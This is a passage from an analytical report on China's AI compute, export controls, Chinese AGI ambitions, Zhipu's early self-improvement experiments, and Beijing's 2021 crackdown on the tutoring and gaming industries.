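Chinese companies also earn little from their models. Rhodium put the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion, a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report and less than 8% of this year's infrastructure spending. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, so the three companies have been borrowing and selling investments. Liang Wenfeng has said DeepSeek can't afford to train the largest models. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks financing will probably constrain China more than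 chips will in the long run.

### Chips and clusters

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share has risen from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch's data. China received about 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker.

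ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had about 2.7 million H100-equivalents of computing power in spring 2026, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and capacity rented abroad. Another ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the amount of AI work done in China and got 2.8 million. The agreement depends on the second estimate's assumption that Chinese chips run at 20% of their capacity. At 40%, the same work would need only half as many chips.

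Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. All the compute available to companies, universities and ministries in China would therefore have been about one and a half times what OpenAI used, and less than OpenAI and Google DeepMind used together.

Lin Junyang, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, has said that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. The national ratio of about seven doesn't contradict this, since many companies share China's stock of compute. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think-tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute would alone give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies recover roughly half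 of that lead through distillation.

The largest American data centres are also far bigger than the Chinese ones that analysts have been able to measure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company documents that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion. The site has 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. It is close in scale to the clusters that American companies were building in early 2025.

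### What Huawei can make

Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's chips would be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even Huawei's newest chip does only about half as much arithmetic as an H100.

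Export controls hold Huawei back in two ways. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's supplier does. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. To reach 1.5 million chips, it has had to use slower memory in half of them. Another 500,000 or so depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

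Chinese chips are also harder to use because their supporting software is less mature. Officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, but the attempt failed and delayed the model's release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek did use Huawei's chips for some of V4's training, but Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei didn't specify which stage, and the later stages take much less compute than the first.

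### Smuggled and rented chips

China has far more compute than Huawei's output and legal imports can account for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling by two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the quantities they typically sell. Together, the two methods give a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

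Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China's compute, so it should count as an upper limit, not a likely value. Moonshot trains its models on rented computing power, mostly abroad. Because rent is a running cost, figures for Chinese capital spending miss much of what Moonshot uses.

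The US Commerce Department moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Operators of overseas data centres now need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Those already doing so must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The threshold is 750 H100-equivalents, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. That is little more than a thousandth of what SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. GSMinfo also reports that Moonshot has given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

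Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One source thought Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Companies differ a good deal in how exposed they are to losing overseas computing power. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on data centres abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei.

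Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but delayed it and released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation. The new rule may push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later, but it took effect only in the second half of November, so it can hardly explain why Zhipu was already late.

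### Staff, electricity and data

According to Qian, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and salaries at Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of American ones. She adds that the shortage of compute makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers because they have less freedom to try new ideas.

Many of the best Chinese-born researchers work in the United States, where they made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in 2025. Some prominent ones have returned to China, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. But of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This is good evidence against a large return migration, but weaker evidence about the supply of talent in China, because it leaves out researchers who never moved abroad. DeepSeek's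 success suggests that Chinese universities train capable researchers.

Electricity is China's clearest advantage among the inputs to AI, although Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of the supply and that China still generates less per person than the United States. Abundant power still helps China run inefficient chips. By Epoch's figures, Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 for OpenAI's computing fleet. China can supply that extra power more easily than most countries.

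Qian doubts that China will benefit from its huge quantities of data, including surveillance data, though some people expect it to. Developers in both countries first train their models on much the same internet content, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. WeChat and other large Chinese platforms keep outside companies from collecting their data. The later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and carry out tasks, now matter much more than they did. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that they accounted for about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and projects 55% for late 2026. These stages require specialised data, and the Chinese industry that produces it is much less developed than the American one.

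### Too few chips or too little will?

ChinaTalk's sceptic argued in 2025 that China's low spending showed a lack of belief in AGI. By one estimate, China had added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. But their owners had spread them over many small data centres and left many underused, and no investor had offered to bring them together. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also criticised the inefficient allocation of chips under China's industrial policy. Liang Wenfeng had complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns.

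The believer in the same debate replied that Chinese companies would build large clusters if American controls let them buy the chips. Black-market prices support this, since smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and companies would hardly pay that much for chips they had no use for. Smuggling may also explain some of the scattering of chips. One seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and small batches of different models are hard to combine into one large cluster.

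Recent fundraising has undermined the sceptic's point about investors. Four start-ups that raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 raised 20 times as much in the first eight months of 2026. The state has also invested heavily in chipmaking, including $47 billion in the third round of its semiconductor "Big Fund". Chinese-made chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90% before 2023. Chan compares this drive for self-sufficiency to the Manhattan Project, though he also told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. As the sceptic noted, a government could want its own chips for ordinary economic or military reasons.

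The strongest evidence for a lack of will is that the state has discouraged and limited purchases of American chips. In August 2025, Beijing warned companies against buying the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that when Washington later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. That meant giving up a lot of computing power, since three million H200s would provide more than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A government that expected AGI within two or three years and was determined to get there first would probably have taken the chips, while one planning for decades of rivalry, in which Washington could cut off supplies at any time, might well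 refuse them.

Chinese AI companies seem to want more compute than they can get, and they are short of money as well as chips, so their low spending is poor evidence that they lack ambition. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now in return for a chip industry that Washington can't cut off. Its import limits are therefore fairly good evidence that the state is not trying to advance AI as fast as it can.

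How China uses additional chips should show which explanation is right. If a chip shortage is holding China back, new chips should go quickly into a few very large clusters for training frontier models and be heavily used. If China lacks the will, companies and local governments will spread them among chatbots, advertising systems and provincial data centres, and many will stand idle.

Triolo calls 2027 critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Who gets those chips should also become clear that year. If officials direct most of Huawei's best chips to one or two laboratories, or drop the limits on imports from Nvidia, that would be strong evidence that Beijing has decided to race. If the limits stay in place and Huawei's chips go to dozens of customers, the sceptic's explanation will look more plausible, at least as an account of the state's behaviour.

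## What are China's leaders and AI companies trying to build?

China's leaders mainly want to see AI used throughout the economy and to have chips and software that the US government can't cut off. They have mentioned AGI, or general-purpose AI, in a few documents, but none of their main plans sets a date for reaching it. Several Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have named AGI as their goal, and in September 2026 Zhipu assigned most of a new $5 billion to its next models and to a system it hopes will train itself.

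### The 2017 plan and the Politburo's sentence on AGI

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also called for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030.

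The drafters clearly wanted to lead the world in AI, and wrote of building a "first-mover advantage". But they meant AI of every kind, including speech recognition, self-driving cars, robots and brain-inspired chips. The Chinese term for AGI appears in passing, in a list of research topics under big data, and the English translators rendered it as "common AI".

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an October 2025 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, takes this entry as evidence that general intelligence was a core research target from the start. It also cites a line about AI with strong "generalization capabilities", but in machine learning, generalisation usually just means performing well on data the model wasn't trained on. These are only a few words in a very long plan, so they are weak evidence of a national goal.

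The Politburo gave the term "general artificial intelligence" much more prominence in late April 2023. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* translates the Politburo's sentence as a call to attach importance to developing general artificial intelligence, build an innovation ecosystem for it and guard against risks. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* shows that the sentence came straight after a passage on charging stations for electric vehicles.

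State newspapers then explained the term, mostly in its modest sense. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate cites an article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, that contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI and described general-purpose AI as being in its "early stages". A June 2023 commentary listed office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting among the areas that could benefit from AI, according to the South China Morning Post. *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (Ma, 2024), a China Daily article, defined AGI as versatility in tasks such as writing essays, checking programs for bugs and making business plans. By that definition, AGI existed before the Politburo mentioned it, because ChatGPT could already do all of these tasks.

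The Economic Daily, another state newspaper, defined the Politburo's term more ambitiously, as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is much closer to AGI in the American sense. So the state press didn't settle what the term meant, although most of its examples were ordinary. Ma's article also reported that a national legislator had called for a national AGI plan, which suggests that China had none by March 2024.

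Beijing's city government responded to the Politburo within weeks. According to Heide, it planned to pool compute with Alibaba's cloud business, gather training data, and fund research on large models and other routes to general AI. It also wanted research on making models follow human intentions. Local officials evidently took the sentence as support for the kind of models OpenAI was building, whatever the Politburo thought those models would become.

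### Self-reliance and adoption in 2025

In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. ChinaTalk considers DeepSeek's success the obvious reason. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wanted China to "win superiority" in AI. He asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, for Chinese high-end chips and basic software, and for a strong focus on applications. He also asked for systems to monitor AI and warn early of risks.

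Jamestown describes the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI as something China could attain. But Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session that the official summary does not mention language models, AGI or superintelligence. The Politburo had used the Chinese term for AGI two years earlier. Its absence from the summary of a session on AI, soon after DeepSeek had made AGI a popular topic, counts against Jamestown's interpretation.

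Four months later, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) set targets for the spread of AI. The AI Plus programme covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. A new generation of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) are meant to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The goal for 2035 is a fully "intelligent" economy and society.

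The sentences that set the targets don't specify what the percentages are a share of, so officials might count people, companies or devices sold. The targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is. Jamestown calls them "AGI-linked", but the passages it quotes are about agents and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). AI Plus does give Chinese developers a large home market for better models, since people won't keep using agents that fail at their tasks.

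### "Explore" AGI, says the five-year plan

China's leaders mentioned AGI again in March 2026, in the five-year plan that runs to 2030. In *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the consultancy Trivium China translates the clause as a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is right only if the passing mention in 2017 doesn't count.

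Trivium suggests that the planners chose "explore" because they aren't convinced that ever larger models are the only route to more general AI. An earlier use of the phrase supports this. In 2023, Beijing's city government wrote of "exploring new paths" to AGI (Jamestown's translation), by which it meant robots and brain-inspired systems.

The government's annual work report, published the same month, didn't mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, who writes about Chinese technology, infers in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan that officials regard AGI as a longer-term goal.

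It is hard to tell how much the clause matters. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, notes that the clause takes up less than half a sentence of a 140-page document. In a later comment, the same writer added that five-year plans usually influence which provincial leaders get promoted, so this one would commit state resources in a way the 2017 plan had not. That is plausible for goals officials can count, such as data centres or robots, but it's hard to see how a provincial governor would prove progress in exploring paths.

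The rest of the plan clearly treats AI in general as important. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. He also found military metaphors about storming fortified positions. Paul Triolo noted that the planners want to explore building very large computing clusters, which a race to AGI would require. But the plan's strongest language, a call for "extraordinary measures", is about self-reliance in chips, basic software, machine tools and other technologies that China buys abroad.

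The plan will also give leading companies "greater autonomy" to choose their technical approaches and partners in state-funded projects, according to Ben Murphy of Georgetown University. A Chinese company can therefore pursue AGI, perhaps with public money, even if nobody in the Politburo expects it to succeed.

### What the company leaders want

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yan Junjie of MiniMax all committed themselves to AGI well before 2026. Yan compared the road to AGI with the Long March, the Communists' gruelling retreat of the 1930s.

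Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, gave a commercial reason for pursuing AGI. In early 2025 he called it his company's ultimate goal and said he expected it to have more than 80% of human capabilities. He argued that because wages make up about half of the world's GDP, AGI would create the world's largest industry. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to Jamestown.

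Tang Jie of Zhipu has gone further by shifting his company's priority from short-term revenue to AGI. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote in a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*. The Korean news site OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* reports that the policy covers the next two years. Tang wants models that can pursue a project for months or years, companies that run without staff, and AI that writes its own code, produces its own data and trains itself. He suspects that American companies are building clusters of one or two million chips to develop this kind of self-training AI.

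In the letter, Tang also says he plans to build human ethics, social norms and national law into his models from the beginning instead of adding safety filters afterwards, and that he wants AI to be loyal to the laws of the state. To check that this works, he promised to spend on the order of 10 billion yuan on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Wu and Tang both want AGI, but they mean quite different things by it. Wu defines it as 80% of human capabilities, which is less than most American definitions require. Tang describes a system that would equal the combined intelligence of all humanity and could produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity, which is closer to superintelligence.

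Some Chinese technology leaders have been skeptical of the pursuit of AGI. Robin Li of Baidu thought that nobody knew how to reach it. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI withdrew from building foundation models. The investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu called believers in AGI "delusional" in 2024, but by February 2025 he said DeepSeek had almost converted him.

These doubts date from early 2025 or before, and investors have since favoured those who believe in AGI. In early 2025, no major Chinese AI start-up was valued above $3.3 billion, excluding the self-funded DeepSeek. By July 2026, Zhipu had a higher market value than Baidu, according to OhmyNews. Founders therefore have an incentive to talk about AGI, which appeals to investors and researchers. Tang's letter is more credible than most such talk because he was giving up revenue, but it came two months before a large fundraising.

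### Models that help to improve themselves

In autumn 2026, Chinese developers began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement. On 13 September, Zhipu announced that about 60% of the $5 billion it had just raised would support its next generation of models and its "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) describes the whole 60% as money for self-improvement, which probably overstates the share, since Zhipu would have trained a new model anyway.

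Zhipu plans for its models to generate and check much of their own training data, build the practice tasks that train their successors, and improve the software that runs them. Tang published results for the software work on 17 September. 吕 (2026) reported in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* that, in two weeks, an AI agent had done most of the work of getting GLM-5.3-Flash to run on Chinese chips and had roughly tripled the amount of work the system could handle. The full service runs on more than 100,000 Chinese chips.

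Tang found that the agent often got stuck because it couldn't work out why a change had made things worse, and rarely because it couldn't write code. A message that speed has fallen by 20% doesn't show where the fault lies, and a full test of the system takes hours. So his engineers built small, quick tests that show whether a calculation is correct, where the time goes and which option is faster under which conditions. Using these tests, the agent traced a delay in moving data between parts of the system and cut the time lost from over 30% to under 1%.

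Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, but that the smallest version of the loop now existed. People still set the goals, build the tests and approve risky changes. The result is also a gain in speed, and running a model three times faster doesn't make it more capable. But faster software frees scarce chips for research, and Tang argues that each completed task can become training material for the next model. This reuse of completed tasks would make the loop recursive, but Zhipu hasn't yet shown how large the effect is.

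Also on 17 September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a five-stage road map for AI that improves itself. At the first stage, an AI system makes improvements that engineers have designed. Next it chooses how to upgrade itself, and later it decides what new information or experience it needs. At the last stage it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. Zhipu's agent seems to be somewhere between the first two stages. The researchers gave no timetable and wanted verified test environments to make sure updates are safe.

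*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. American labs have much the same goal and far more compute. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the South China Morning Post (in an article republished by CNA) that American labs still appeared to be several months ahead.

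### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Jamestown makes the fullest case that China is pursuing general AI. It argues that frontier research and widespread use are parts of one strategy, in which adoption earns money and political support while research keeps general AI under Chinese control. The institutions it lists are better evidence than the national plans. In 2020, Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI in 2023, the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and Shanghai started an AGI programme in April 2025.

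ChinaTalk's believer also cites a Bank of China programme, announced in January 2025, to provide 1 trillion yuan to the AI industry over five years. He quotes Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, as writing in the People's Daily that the world was moving from weak to strong AI.

This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state have paid for AGI research since before ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence of a race. Jamestown mentions no deadline for AGI itself and no national project to pool the best chips and researchers. Some of its examples are also rather modest. The competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were for applications of general AI, and when the industry ministry discussed "general large models" in June 2025, it wanted them for upgrading factories. The Bank of China's money also covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. Beijing's limits on Nvidia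 imports are further evidence against a race.

### Efficiency, adoption and robots

Kyle Chan argues in a Brookings commentary that China is running other races, including one to get more out of each chip. Alibaba and Moonshot store a model's numbers in shorter, less precise formats, which can halve the memory it needs, and DeepSeek has found ways for a model to attend to only part of a long text at a time. Chinese developers also compete for users by giving models away, and have overtaken American developers in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

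The last race Chan describes is to put AI into physical products, where Chinese manufacturers have a large advantage. Several Chinese companies already sell phones on which an AI agent can operate other apps, and others are preparing to make thousands of humanoid robots. Driverless taxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States, according to Angela Zhang of the University of Southern California in DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan.

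Chan's account fits the AI Plus targets very well but the leading laboratories less well. He treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in a country where people discuss AGI less, but with Yang, Yan and Tang added, the exceptions include the heads of most of the companies with near-frontier models. Efficiency is also ambiguous evidence, because a company that wanted to reach AGI first would work on it too if it couldn't buy enough chips. Chan himself attributes the approach partly to export controls and a lack of money. His argument would be stronger if Chinese developers had plenty of chips and still preferred small, cheap models.

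### Is anyone in China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI and that the real race was between American companies. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. They wanted AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

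ChinaTalk's sceptic agreed, noting that official documents group AGI with other emerging technologies. The industry ministry put it in the same funding round as the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of a new party commission on science and technology, said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer dismissed this as diplomacy meant for a foreign audience. That may be so, but China's funding and domestic plans also support the sceptic's view.

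This argument still fits the Chinese government well. The five-year plan hasn't changed it much, and I know of no later document that makes AGI a national target. The argument fits Chinese companies less well. The American government has no Manhattan Project for AGI either, and Garrison Lovely wrote in a reply to *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* that the United States isn't racing to AGI, but some American companies are. If those companies' behaviour is enough to call America a racer, then Zhipu's behaviour since July 2026 should be enough to call China one, though Zhipu has a fraction of their resources.

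### The fast follower

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, offered another explanation in November 2024, reproduced in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024). He drew on reports from Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcaster who had just visited China. Branwen argued that Chinese science rewards safe, incremental work but excels at following up once the government sets a clear target, and that nobody there would risk a billion dollars on one training run without approval from the top. In his view, China could let the Americans find the way to AGI, then copy the results and sell them more cheaply, as the carmaker BYD did to Tesla.

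Branwen then questioned what the United States would gain by winning. He argued that once it built AGI, other countries would know that this was possible and roughly how to do it. Xi would declare an emergency, and China might have its own AGI a year later. The race itself could therefore turn China from a relaxed follower into a determined competitor. To benefit from winning, the United States would have to use its one-year lead to do something decisive, such as sabotaging Chinese laboratories or threatening air strikes. Branwen doubted that advocates of a race had any idea what they would do.

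Branwen's source is the weak point in his argument. A commenter, 1a3orn, checked the podcast and found that Hsu had described national plans to build data centres, make chips and keep up with AI. The "quiet confidence" that Branwen took for apathy was confidence that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI. Hsu then corrected the record himself, writing that government and industry were coordinating to stay at the frontier of AI, AGI and superintelligence, and would pursue obvious big wins. But he also found fewer people in China who expected AI to transform or destroy the world, and certainly none in top government posts.

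Hsu's corrected version describes the state better than any of the other accounts. It explains why Beijing spends heavily on chips and computing networks, keeps AGI in its plans as something to explore, and doesn't concentrate its resources on reaching it first. It also fits a steady lag of around half a year, although a company that wanted to lead but lacked chips would trail by about as much.

It is less clear whether a follower could speed up in time. Copying works well when the leader sells access to its models and publishes some of its methods. If the leading company keeps its best models for its own research and they make that research much faster, a follower has little to copy and less time to do it. American defences against distillation also limit copying, but to a lesser degree. Tang seems to expect this, since he is investing in self-improvement before anyone has shown a finished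 version.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

People who worry about AI made many confident statements about China between 2023 and 2025. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects some of them and accuses the LessWrong community of refusing to admit its mistakes. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for limits on AI, saw "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. A forecaster wrote that China lacked both the resources and the interest to compete with the United States on AGI.

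Leahy's statement is out of date, because GLM-5.3's ability to build cyberattacks is a risk from a non-Western country. Leahy replied that he had been right at the time, because only Americans were then encouraging a race, and that others had since joined, as he had feared. The forecast about resources and interest is also largely out of date. Chinese companies have far less compute than their rivals, but enough to stay within months of them, and several of their leaders say they want AGI. The forecast is still defensible only as a statement about the top of the government.

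Branwen's description of Chinese companies as unwilling to take risks also looks wrong now. Zhipu alone is putting about $3 billion into its next models and self-training, although that money is not all for one training run. Lovely conceded that part of Branwen's comment no longer held up as well. He thought DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI, but he would call China a racer only after something dramatic, such as the state gathering large amounts of compute into a national project.

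The review's own author overestimated China's progress, insisting that it had "obviously caught up" and was by some measures winning. Later tests don't support this, because the best Chinese models still trail by several months.

Another participant argued instead that the Communist Party values stability and control too much to be the first to build unsafe AGI. This prediction is untested because no Chinese company has been far enough ahead for Beijing to face the choice. The best available evidence is how the party has treated other profitable industries that it came to regard as harmful.

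## What did the state do to the tutoring and gaming industries?

In July 2021 the Chinese government ended most for-profit tutoring in school subjects, an industry worth about $100 billion. A month later it cut the time under-18s could spend on online games to three hours in an ordinary week. Large companies obeyed both rules quickly. Fewer children now have tutors, though some families hire them illegally. Families that still pay for tutoring spend more per child. It is less clear whether children play fewer games. In December 2023 the games regulator proposed limits on in-game spending by players of all ages. Game companies' shares fell sharply, and the regulator dropped the plan within about a month.

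### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

The state was already disciplining internet companies when it turned to tutoring and games. On 3 November 2020 the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing of Ant Group, a payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. Ant had expected to raise at least $34 billion, which would have been a record for a share offering. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for stopping merchants from also selling on rival platforms.

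The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) the following month for breaking data laws. In all three cases officials punished a company but left its line of business legal, whereas in tutoring they abolished most of the business.

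### The double reduction policy

Chinese officials had been trying to lighten pupils' workload since 1988. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes decades of vague rules that local governments found hard to monitor, while families spent more and more on tutoring. This time Xi Jinping himself chaired the meeting that approved the Double Reduction policy, on 21 May 2021, according to the education ministry's answers to reporters.

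The party and the State Council published the policy on 24 July as *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021). People usually call it the "double reduction" because it covers both homework and tutoring. It applies mainly to grades 1 to 9, roughly ages six to 15.

The new rules made it almost impossible to run a tutoring business in school subjects. Local governments had to stop licensing new companies and to re-register existing ones as non-profits. Tutoring companies could no longer raise money on the stock market, and listed companies could no longer invest in them or buy their assets. Foreign investors could not hold stakes, even through variable interest entities, the contractual structures that many Chinese internet companies use to sell shares abroad.

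The policy also banned classes in school subjects at weekends, on public holidays and during school vacations, when children were free to attend. Online lessons could last no more than 30 minutes and had to end by 9 p.m. The policy banned advertising for tutoring and put fees under government guidance. Art, music and sports classes were largely exempt, and Liu and colleagues note that companies teaching senior high-school pupils could still make a profit.

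The other half of the policy concerned schools. They could not set written homework in the first two grades, and daily homework could take at most an hour in grades 3 to 6 and 90 minutes in grades 7 to 9. They also had to look after pupils until around the end of the working day. Higher authorities would judge counties and schools partly by how much tutoring and family spending fell, and would investigate officials who failed to act. The party wanted an effective reduction within a year and "remarkable results" within three.

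Chongqing Keji Bao (2021), a local newspaper, printed the education ministry's reasons. The ministry considered children's workload one of the most serious problems in compulsory education. It complained that tutors taught ahead of the school curriculum, that some charged high fees, and that investors had put too much money into the industry. Some companies had refused refunds or disappeared with parents' money. The policy also mentions parents' anxiety and pupils' right to rest.

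### What happened to the tutoring companies

Investors sold their shares as soon as news of the policy leaked. *Pivot or else* (Lau, 2021) reported that New Oriental, the country's largest tutoring company, lost about 70% of its value in less than a week. The company had employed 105,200 people, including 54,200 teachers (Euronews, 2022). Its founder, Yu Minhong, wrote in January 2022 that it had dismissed 60,000. *Top Chinese education company laid off 60,000 people after Beijing's crackdown* (ABC 17 News) reported that he also said it had spent nearly 20 billion yuan on refunds, staff compensation and ending leases.

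Yu also wrote that revenue had fallen by 80%. He can't have meant a full financial year, since the company's accounts show a fall from $4.3 billion to $3.1 billion in the year to May 2022. TAL Education, the company's largest rival, was hit harder. Liu and colleagues report that TAL stopped teaching school subjects to grades 1 to 9 at the end of 2021 and lost 77% of its revenue in the following financial year.

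By early 2022, all 25 listed tutoring companies had stopped teaching school subjects to primary and middle-school pupils, according to ministry figures in *Number of tutoring institutions plummets* (Zou, 2022). The number of in-person tutoring companies had fallen from 124,000 to 9,728, and the number of online ones from 263 to 34. The companies that remained were non-profits. Government guidance had lowered their prices by more than 40%, and officials were supervising the 13 billion yuan that parents had paid in advance (Asia News Network, 2022).

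The ministry's figures cover the legal industry. Liu and colleagues also counted tutoring institutions on Gaode, a popular Chinese map app, and found little decline over the same years. Some of the listings may have been out of date, and some companies may have kept their premises and taught something else. But the count is still a reason to doubt that more than 90% of tutoring itself disappeared.

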